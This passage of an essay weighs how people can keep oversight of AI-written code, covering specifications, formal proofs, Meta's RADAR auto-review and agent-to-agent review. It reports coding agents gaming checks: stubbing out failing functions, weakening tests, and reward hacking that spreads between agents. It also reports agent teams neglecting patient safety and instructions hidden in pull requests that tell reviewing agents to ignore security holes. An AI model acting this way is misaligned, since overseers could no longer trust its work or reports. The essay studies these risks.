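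Gholinejad expects this to work because decisions and contracts are short, stable and far fewer than changes, so a person can still judge them when there is too much code to read. Another argument is that the project's owners should make the decisions because they answer for the costs and risks being traded off, even if an agent might predict the consequences better than any engineer.

Gholinejad has built a system along these lines, called OSTEON, for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and reports no measured effect. In its first version, scripts check whether the records are out of date, but an agent reviews each change against them. The review therefore depends on the agent's judgment and is less mechanical than the proposal suggests.

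### How agents differ from compilers

A compiler starts from a nearly complete specification, because the source code and the rules of the language determine what the program must do for almost every input. The compiler only chooses how the machine will do it. But if a clinic asks an agent to let patients cancel appointments online, the agent has to decide how late they may cancel, whether they get a refund, and whether the doctor receives a message. These are decisions about what the software does, and the clinic may never learn that the agent made them.

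A longer specification would help only up to a point, because one that settled every such question would be nearly as detailed as the program, and somebody would have to understand it. Specifications save the most effort when a requirement is much simpler than the code that meets it. For example, a fast routine for sorting a list can be intricate, while the requirement fits in a sentence. A hospital's billing rules are mostly special cases, so their specification would be long too.

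A compiler with the same settings normally turns the same source into an equivalent program, but two runs of an agent can fill the gaps in a specification differently. When a team regenerates its code, the new version may therefore drop behavior that users relied on but nobody had written down.

Agents can also meet a target without doing the intended work. When the engineer Jarred Sumner asked Claude to get the parts of a large program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Martin lists bogus tests among the predictable faults of AI-written code. If an agent can edit the tests used to check its work, it may pass only because it weakened them. To address this, Martin says the checks must not come from the same place as the code, which seems the minimum for this position. People would have to prevent the agent from changing the specification and acceptance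 tests it has to satisfy.

Haldar accepts that agents are not compilers yet, and that developers usually can't safely discard the code and regenerate it. The disagreement with the first position is therefore partly about timing. But more reliable agents would not remove the gaps in a specification. Even a very capable agent would have to guess the clinic's refund policy if nobody had stated it.

### The Bun rewrite

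The compiler analogy works much better when a nearly complete specification already exists. One example is Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and so has a stake in the result.

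Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Its developers kept finding memory errors of kinds that the Rust compiler rejects automatically, but Sumner estimated that rewriting it in Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. At their peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

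The old program served as the specification, and its test suite did most of the checking. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and verified by hand that the tests were really running. Sumner also checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but did not say what share.

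The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Nobody could have read them all in 11 days, since that would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night. If a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, which is an assumption and not a measured rate, the job would take 5,046 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At twice that speed, it would still take about 15 months. At the slower rate, reading the new code would have taken nearly as much labor as Sumner estimated for writing it by hand.

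Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, uses less memory and runs 2% to 5% faster. The rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one, the agents had set a limit to 64 where the original used 2,048 in some cases. A comment beside the number marked it as a placeholder for a later phase. Bun crashed when real projects hit the lower limit. Extensive tests and the reviewing agents had both missed the fault, but someone who read the comment would have had a good chance of catching it.

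Bun's translation from Zig to Rust supports a narrower claim than the second position needs. Sumner asked for a translation that kept the structure of the original, and says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code. In Naur's terms, the people who had the theory of the program kept it. They could also use the working Zig program to settle what the Rust version should do. A team whose agents build software from a page of requirements has neither advantage.

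### A small example of a proof

Even 1.4 million checks cover only particular cases. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code has a stated property in every case the statement covers.

Suppose a clinic takes a deposit of *d* dollars and keeps $20 of it if the patient cancels with less than 24 hours' notice. With *h* hours of notice, an agent's code computes the refund like this:

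- if *h* ≥ 24, the refund is *d*
- if *h* < 24, the refund is *d* − 20.

The clinic wants a guarantee that a refund is never negative and never exceeds the deposit. As a property, for all whole numbers *d* ≥ 0 and *h* ≥ 0,

0 ≤ refund(*d*, *h*) ≤ *d*.

A developer might test the code with deposits of $50 and $80, and every test would pass. A proof has to cover all deposits, so it goes through the code case by case. With at least 24 hours' notice, the refund is *d*, and 0 ≤ *d* ≤ *d* holds. With less notice, the refund is *d* − 20, which is no more than *d*. But it is negative whenever *d* is below 20, and the statement allows such deposits. The proof fails, which exposes a bug in the code. A patient who paid a $15 deposit and canceled late would get a refund of −$5, meaning they would owe another $5.

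Using the larger of *d* − 20 and 0 fixes this. The result can't be negative, and it can't exceed *d* because neither *d* − 20 nor 0 does. The proof now holds for every deposit and notice period.

In a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Nobody has to read a proof that an agent writes, however long it is, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. People still have to trust the kernel and understand the statement being proved. This division of labor is attractive for the second position because the statement can be one line long.

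A program that never refunded anybody would also satisfy that line, though. The clinic could specify the whole refund rule, and a proof of it would rule out that program. But the proof would not establish whether $20 is a fair charge, or whether a patient who cancels on Sunday, when the office is closed, has given enough notice for a Monday morning appointment.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software, so this discussion had little practical relevance. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification has historically taken years of expert effort. Anthropic and the startup Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

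Existing tests supplied the precise statements that the project needed to prove. Google's OSS-Fuzz tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes the input to part of the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the researchers turned the tests' expected outcomes into properties. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that on any input under 64 megabytes the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

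This guarantee is far stronger than what fuzzing provides. No machine could try every input of even 100 bytes, let alone 64 megabytes. The proof attempt also turned up real faults, as the failed refund proof did. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, says Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

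OpenNET estimates that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. At the assumed reading speed of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 450 working years to read them all. Nobody has to, because the proof checker's kernel checks them.

The guarantee is limited because the proofs treat each program as a single-threaded, self-contained binary for RISC-V processors, running with a fixed memory budget on a model of Linux. OpenNET lists threading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover. Many people run these libraries on x86 processors, which Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* as notably harder to model and much more widely used. Leip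 announces a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Verifying compiled code does remove the need to trust the compiler, which can have bugs.

A proof's explicit limits help engineers diagnose failures. If a program crashes despite a proof that it won't, either an assumption failed or the model is inaccurate, and an engineer can start by checking the list of assumptions. A team with only tests and an approval has no comparable list.

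The bigger limitation is that a proof covers only the property it was written to prove. A library that decoded every image upside down could still be proven never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Because the rules are implicit, someone has to discover them and write them down before anyone can prove that the code follows them.

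### Proving something people care about

Some recent work proves much richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read earlier messages. That property is close to what users want from the software. Agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a formal description of how the processor behaves.

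At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, or a little over three weeks. The reading would be difficult because specifications of cryptography are dense, but it's feasible, and that is the best evidence that the second position can work on important software. The comparison with 6.5 million lines somewhat overstates the saving, because nobody would otherwise have read the proofs. The actual saving depends on how much easier the trusted part is to understand than the library's own code.

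Cryptography is also a favorable case because researchers spent decades agreeing on exact definitions of security before agents arrived. Most businesses have no comparable definitions for refunds or scheduling.

The startup Theorem has a more ambitious idea for reducing human effort. *lf-lean*, its project for translating material from Rocq to Lean, uses what it calls a task-level specification generator. People define success once for a kind of task, and the generator produces a precise specification for each instance, so the number of verified tasks can grow without more human oversight. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. This approach suits translation because the same definition of success applies to every item, as it did in the Bun rewrite. A new feature usually needs its own definition, so human effort would grow with the number of features.

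Agents could also write those definitions, but then people have to check that the statements capture what they meant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a model to formalize one of Anthropic's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification firm, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the code is correct. A proof covers only its own model and specification. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes the code, the model and the property from the same misunderstanding, the kernel will accept the proof.

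People can test a specification against real behavior. OpenNET reports that, in another part of Anthropic's project, Claude generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. This interpreter and the standard one gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the mismatches were known edge cases. This check was possible because a standard interpreter exists. A clinic's new booking system has no such reference, so people would have to decide what the right answers are.

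The word "verified" can hide these differences. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A manager who hears that a component was verified should therefore ask what property was checked, and asking that takes some understanding of the component.

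### Written knowledge goes stale

Most of what Gholinejad wants people to control is prose, which can become false without causing a failure. A context file in a repository, such as AGENTS.md, gives coding agents instructions and facts about the project. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public GitHub repositories and found a context file in a standard location in 220 of them (48.67%).

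Many context files direct agents to other files by path, and a program can check whether those paths resolve. In the median context file that names any paths, between 9.5% and 22% of them do not resolve, depending on what counts as a path. Some of these may be harmless, for example if a path is only an illustration, and Gholinejad says that an unresolved path is a mismatch and not proof of a wrong instruction. The snapshot also can't show the most important decay, such as reversed decisions and outdated reasons, because these leave every path intact.

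Even accurate context files may help less than their popularity suggests. Gholinejad summarizes a controlled evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that context files do not generally improve agents' success at tasks and raise the cost of running them by about a fifth. The agents followed the instructions in the files, but repository overviews did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that the files are useful for specifying non-standard coding practices.

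A plausible explanation is that an agent can work out a repository's layout by reading it, so an overview adds cost but little information. An unusual rule that an agent can't infer from the code is worth writing down. This fits Gholinejad's view that the valuable part is a small set of project-specific facts, whose value depends on keeping them current. The finding is about agents' performance and doesn't show whether the same files help people understand a project.

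Tests and formal specifications stay consistent with the code better than prose does, because a change that violates one makes a check fail, and somebody has to deal with it. But they can still become outdated when requirements change. Suppose the clinic decides to require 48 hours' notice and nobody updates the software. The code still returns a refund between zero and the deposit, so the proof still passes, and patients get refunds under a policy that no longer exists.

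OSTEON tries to catch such cases by recording the source of each fact and checking at the start of each session whether the source has changed. This only works for sources that software can observe, so it would miss a policy that the clinic's managers changed in a meeting without writing it down. Gholinejad also models how changes built on stale records escape review as agents work faster, which gives teams a reason to check the records before work starts.

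Keeping the records current would not be enough. Naur's second group had thorough documentation and still proposed destructive patches, and people who approve changes to a specification could make the same mistake. A specification gives them less to understand than code does, but to meet Naur's test they still need to know why each requirement is there and what would break without it. The second position would be safest if the specification's owners had to pass a comprehension audit on it.

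## The case for letting AI agents review AI-written code

A specification still needs careful reading, and agents can propose changes to it as quickly as they write code. The third position is that other agents should do the reading, since they can keep up. One agent writes a change, another reviews it, and a person sees only the changes that the reviewing agent can't settle.

### From AI critics to AI reviewers

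In an earlier version of this idea, AI reviewed the code but a person made the decision. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique AI-written code so that people could judge it better. According to the summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the critics caught more bugs than unaided people did, and on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic made this mistake less often than the critic alone. That was a good reason to use both, since the model could find possible faults and the person could reject the false ones.

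OpenAI has since put AI review into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents it as one of several checks on code-writing systems that nobody should assume are trustworthy. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did much better when it could read the whole repository than when it saw only the changed lines. Developers welcomed the comments, but their reactions don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

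Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the AI reviewer too much. If they approve whatever it passes, they no longer filter its mistakes, and the AI is in effect the only reviewer. Some newer research leaves the person out altogether. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, for example, measures how many faults repeated AI readings find and how many false alarms they raise.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

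In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that organizations should stop requiring human review for most changes. The paper draws on earlier studies and presents no new experiment.

Code review has four established goals: finding defects, enforcing style and standards, spreading knowledge through the team, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can meet all four at lower cost. A human reviewer usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full file, the test suite, the history of each function and the project's documentation. It can then write a fix, run the tests and finish the review without waiting for someone to be available.

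On this account, human review of agent-written code becomes a formality. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error, and the reviewer approves them because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. As agents write more, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention. The organization then loses the speed it wanted from agents and still lacks the assurance that human review was meant to provide. Bodkin and colleagues similarly observe that approval without understanding is worth little, but they want people to regain that understanding, while Monperrus would no longer require human approval.

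The last part of the argument is about time. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for it. Monperrus concludes that the faults a person would catch after an agent has finished no longer justify this time and delay. That conclusion depends on how many such faults remain, which the paper does not measure.

The proposal is narrower than its title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Routine features, bug fixes and updates would need only an agent's approval.

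### Finding defects and enforcing standards

The claim is easiest to accept for coding standards, since hardly anyone in this debate wants people to check whitespace. Automatic formatters and linters (programs that flag untidy or suspicious code) took over much of this work before agents existed, and agents can also check things like consistent naming.

The evidence on whether agents can catch defects is mixed. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, where the best agents resolve more than 80% of tasks. But each task comes with a description of what is wrong, and a reviewer's main difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong. Human reviewers, however, are not hard to match at finding defects. Monperrus cites work at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews there did not find deep logical bugs.

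*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested but only 16.6% of those that AI agents suggested. Adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions.

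Agents had a lower adoption rate than people, but they made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. At those rates, developers adopted about as many suggestions from agents (14,600) as from people (14,500). The agents also gave developers about 73,000 suggestions to read that they didn't adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people.

Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality. A developer can ignore a correct comment from a bot more easily than one from a colleague, and a person may describe a defect in words without supplying replacement code. The data are also a year old, and reviewing agents have presumably improved. The data still support using agents alongside people to look for defects. Whether agents can replace people depends on what the agents miss, which the study did not measure.

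### Spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware

Monperrus argues that agents can spread knowledge by writing explanations, architectural summaries and updated documentation whenever a team merges a change. These would often be better than a busy colleague's remarks, and they would reach the whole team and remain available after the colleague left.

A developer who relies on an agent's explanations has to know what to ask. Suppose a developer at the clinic wants to let patients move an appointment online. An agent could explain that the billing code assumes appointments never change date, but only if the developer asks about billing. A colleague who had reviewed the billing code would mention it without being asked. Naur's second group had the same trouble with the compiler, because they didn't see which parts of their documentation mattered to their plan.

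The review conversations show some of what people would lose. Zhong and colleagues classified over 95% of agents' comments as defect reports or code improvements. When human reviewers looked at code by other people, 31% of their comments were questions to help them understand it, such as why the author had removed something. Another 4% to 6% of human comments passed on knowledge. Agents rarely asked such questions or passed on knowledge, and at least 85% of the conversations they started ended after their first comment.

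When humans reviewed agent-written code, the share of their comments that sought understanding fell to 17%. The agent that wrote the code may have no lasting reasons to give, and it won't remember the conversation next month. Mandatory human review may therefore teach less than it used to, which partly supports Monperrus's argument.

The paper gives team awareness the least attention. Monperrus lists it among the goals that agents satisfy, but discusses security instead when going through the goals one by one. There is still a partial case for it. A team needs awareness partly to keep two people from building the same thing or making incompatible changes, and an agent that reads every pull request could detect both problems directly. The agent would not help the team decide what to build next, which Willison found hard after losing track of projects whose features an AI had written.

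In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026), who researches developer productivity, wants AI to do routine checks and flag risky changes so that people can spend their review time where judgment matters. Houck points out that full automation would look inevitable if review existed only to find defects. But teams have also used review to share ownership of the code, spread architectural knowledge and teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. Houck thinks many organizations will overlook these other goals.

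In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) agrees that engineers need to understand their systems but argues that they should build that understanding before code review: "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs." Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote the article after a panel discussion with Houck. By the time a pull request arrives, somebody has already chosen a design and built it. Laycock would have engineers explore alternatives earlier, in shared design sessions, and spread knowledge by working in pairs. People would review code by exception, for example when a change crosses a security boundary or the team lacks confidence in it.

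This is a better answer to the knowledge problem than automatic explanations, because people learn by taking part in decisions. Monperrus concedes that teams would need pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations that review provides. These practices take time, so a team that adopts agent review to save time may not introduce them. Laycock rejects using an AI agent as a stand-in for the human reviewer, because that would speed up the old ceremony without anyone reconsidering its purpose.

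### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta has tried a restricted form of agent review on a very large scale, because agents were helping its staff write code faster than people could review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), as a series of filters. A diff that fails any filter goes to a human reviewer.

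1. **Sorting.** RADAR separates diffs by people from diffs by bots, and then sorts the bots' diffs by source. Some come from fixed programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Others come from AI, including an agent called RACER that works from "runbooks", which are prepared prompts for jobs such as removing unused code.
2. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law, and code that needs additional reviews. A runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and have a low rate of reverts and human rejections. Daily limits stop any one runbook from flooding the system.
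3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the diff is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident, and ranks it against other diffs.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the change and sorts its contents into safe and risky categories. Safe ones include formatting, added tests and refactoring that leaves behavior unchanged. The model must be confident to at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, blocks automatic approval.
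5. **Automatic checks.** The diff must also satisfy deterministic checks, which include the results of automated tests.
6. **Landing.** An approved bot diff enters the shared codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land an approved diff immediately and have a colleague review it afterward. If the diff meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

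The usual requirements depend on the source:

| Source of the diff | Does AI review each diff? | Default risk limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed program that Meta has approved | No | None |
| AI source without special approval | Yes | Safest 20% |
| RACER runbook with an established safety record | Yes | Safest 50% |
| Human author | Yes | Safest 5% |

Each part of the company can set its own limits. One part has loosened its risk limit for bots so much that it relies on the AI review instead.

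### What RADAR's results can and can't show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. At its busiest, it reviewed about 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs RADAR landed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These ratios don't compare AI reviewers with human reviewers on equal work, because RADAR handles diffs that Meta has already selected as low risk. The selection alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues explain the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a million diffs cause 100 incidents. The 100,000 flagged diffs would cause 60 of them, and the other 900,000 would cause 40. The flagged group's incident rate would be 13.5 times as high, even if the same people reviewed everything equally well.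 RADAR's usual limits are much stricter, and it also excludes sensitive code, so selection may explain most of the fiftyfold difference.

A fair comparison would send a random half of the diffs that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers, which Meta did not do. Adams and colleagues say that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion is more relevant than the ratios, although it is the company's own judgment, made in hindsight.

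Meta also relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they support this with the same overall ratios and don't report separate rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the newly admitted diffs were riskier than the old ones.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed diffs. No duration can fall by more than 100%, and the paper doesn't explain the figure. Houck plausibly reads it as 3.3 times as fast, or a cut of roughly 70%. The paper also gives a 35% cut in the median time diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review. Simple diffs would probably get through human review faster than average too, so selection affects both figures.

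RADAR is good evidence that a company with strong testing, gradual releases and quick rollbacks can land hundreds of thousands of routine diffs with little or no human review. This supports the part of Monperrus's proposal about routine work. It offers much less support for trusting agents with difficult changes, which RADAR sends to people. It also doesn't show how much the AI reviewer contributed, because the totals include diffs from the fixed programs, which skip AI review.

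Adams and colleagues say a network analysis found that the trade-off between efficiency and the spread of knowledge has been favorable so far, but they don't present the analysis. They also warn that the balance may shift as automation expands.

### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different faults from the first. Suppose a writing agent leaves 100 faults and each of two reviewers catches half of them. Together they catch about 75 if their misses are independent, but only 50 if they miss the same faults. In that case the second review finds nothing new, though it appears to confirm the first. Models trained on similar data could easily miss the same faults.

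*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve this problem.

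Monperrus proposes ensembles, in which several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, must agree before a change is accepted. Song tested a small version of this on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

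Different models found partly different errors. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer. A cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors. This was one small experiment by a single author, so the percentages are weak evidence.

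The experiment also casts doubt on Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic. When Song compared separate sessions of the same model, both sessions caught only 52% of the errors that either one caught. A single approval from an agent therefore depends partly on luck, as a person's can.

How the agents' votes are combined also matters. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that choosing the consensus answer can discard a correct minority and amplify an error that most of the agents share. Monperrus's version avoids this if every agent must approve a change, because a single dissenter can then block it. But requiring unanimous approval also produces more false alarms. If five reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound changes, independently of one another, together they will block 41% of sound changes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models tend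 to criticize correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. If a person then has to decide which objections are valid, much of the time saved is lost.

Most AI review on GitHub doesn't look like the work of a diverse ensemble. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had also received an AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 84% of them, and a different product reviewed it in 18%, with some receiving both. These shares don't show how often the writer and reviewer used the same model, because two products can run on the same model and one product can run several. The study also could not establish whether people reviewed the same pull requests. According to Trębacz, the reviewer and the writer at OpenAI are both part of the same Codex model.

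### Agents that check less in a team

Adding reviewers can also change how carefully each agent works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

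No program could meet both the safety and savings goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, each assigned one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap didn't consistently grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a news recommendation task.

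Srinivasan and colleagues then required each coder to get a reviewer's approval. They tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

The reason appears to be diffusion of responsibility, which studies have also found in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix the problem after discovering it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker for news recommendations.

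The study also found that teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any file, and the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone. Supporters of agent review should probably adopt this arrangement. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and their safety score measures how agents chose between conflicting goals more than how well they found bugs. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that more reviewers make a team of agents safer.

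### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a codebase can also learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass the test only by writing code aimed at it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

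When agents could see that the automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. A working pull request system gives agents this kind of information, because they can read the merged code and see that it passed.

Vaid also put an AI reviewer in charge of acceptance, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record went on to cheat, although the record nearly always labeled it as rejected. A reviewer can therefore reject almost every cheat while the rejected work still prompts other agents to cheat. The cheats it catches stay out of the codebase, but it faces more of them and has more chances to miss one.

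An organization could respond by hiding rejected work from other agents. Vaid's results support this, but Vaid didn't test it in a real system. Warnings from honest agents also helped. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. The choice of model mattered most, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they can't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary work.

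Outsiders can exploit a reviewing agent more directly. Someone who submits a pull request can hide instructions in a comment or a variable name, telling the agent to ignore a security hole. Monperrus accepts that no complete defense exists and that human reviewers don't have this weakness.

### What agents fail to see in code

A reviewing agent also has to understand the code. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) tested this with artificial programs of controlled size. Agents were often nearly perfect on tasks such as removing unused code from a large program, because they could write small scripts to search the code.

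The agents did worse when they had to compare the meaning of code. In the harder task, two sections of code did mostly the same calculations but differed in a few lines. Balepur and colleagues disguised the shared logic by renaming variables, reordering lines and rewriting formulas. The agents had to move all the equivalent code into a common section and leave only the real differences. Accuracy fell as each section grew from 5 lines to 200 and as the number of real differences rose. Leaving the variable names unchanged helped most, which suggests that the agents relied heavily on names to judge what code did.

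A reviewer needs this ability to spot that a new function duplicates an old one, or that a copied rule differs from the original in one place. But the agents' edits kept the programs working in over 90% of cases, and when they failed, it was usually by leaving too much code unmerged, which is untidy but not dangerous. The study had no human participants, and people would surely struggle to compare 200 disguised lines too. Newer models have also overtaken the ones it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The result is a reason to test reviewing agents on this ability rather than infer it from their success at editing.

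### Who reviews the exceptions

Monperrus and Laycock would both still have people review the risky and unusual changes, as Meta does. Those changes demand the most knowledge of the surrounding code, much of which agents would have written and approved. If agents alone review 19 of every 20 changes to the clinic's booking system, the developer who reviews the twentieth has to judge it against 19 others that nobody on the team has read.

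Laycock's design sessions and pairing might give that developer enough knowledge, but they would cover the team's decisions and could miss those the agents made along the way. The arrangement also depends on agents recognizing which changes need a person. Monperrus wants reviewing agents to say when they are unsure, but an agent has no reason to be unsure about a fault it doesn't notice.

People could check for this by reading a random sample of the changes that agents approve. If they read 300 and found no serious fault, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved changes had a serious fault they would recognize. Three hundred is few compared with the 25,000 diffs that RADAR can review in a day. The readers would still have to know the codebase well enough to recognize a fault, so the organization would have to keep some people working on it.

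## The case for making agents keep their work understandable

The way the agents wrote the other 19 changes partly determines how long the clinic's developer needs to judge the twentieth. If the agents kept their code short, stayed within what the clinic asked for and recorded their reasons, the developer might catch up in an afternoon. The fourth position would require agents to work this way. Its aim is legibility, meaning the people responsible can follow the work in the time they have.

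Supporters regard lost understanding as partly a product of how companies train and instruct agents. In one common form of reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task several times and the trainers run tests on each attempt. The credit for an attempt depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

credit = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) criticizes training that reinforces passing attempts equally, even though they can differ in how much review and rework they need. Suppose that 4 of 8 attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every passing attempt gets a credit of +1, whether it is a clean change of 20 lines or a tangled one of 400.

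Users' reactions don't necessarily correct this. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents mostly take feedback from logs of past sessions and use it in later training. A user who accepts a change without understanding it may leave much the same log as one who understood it.

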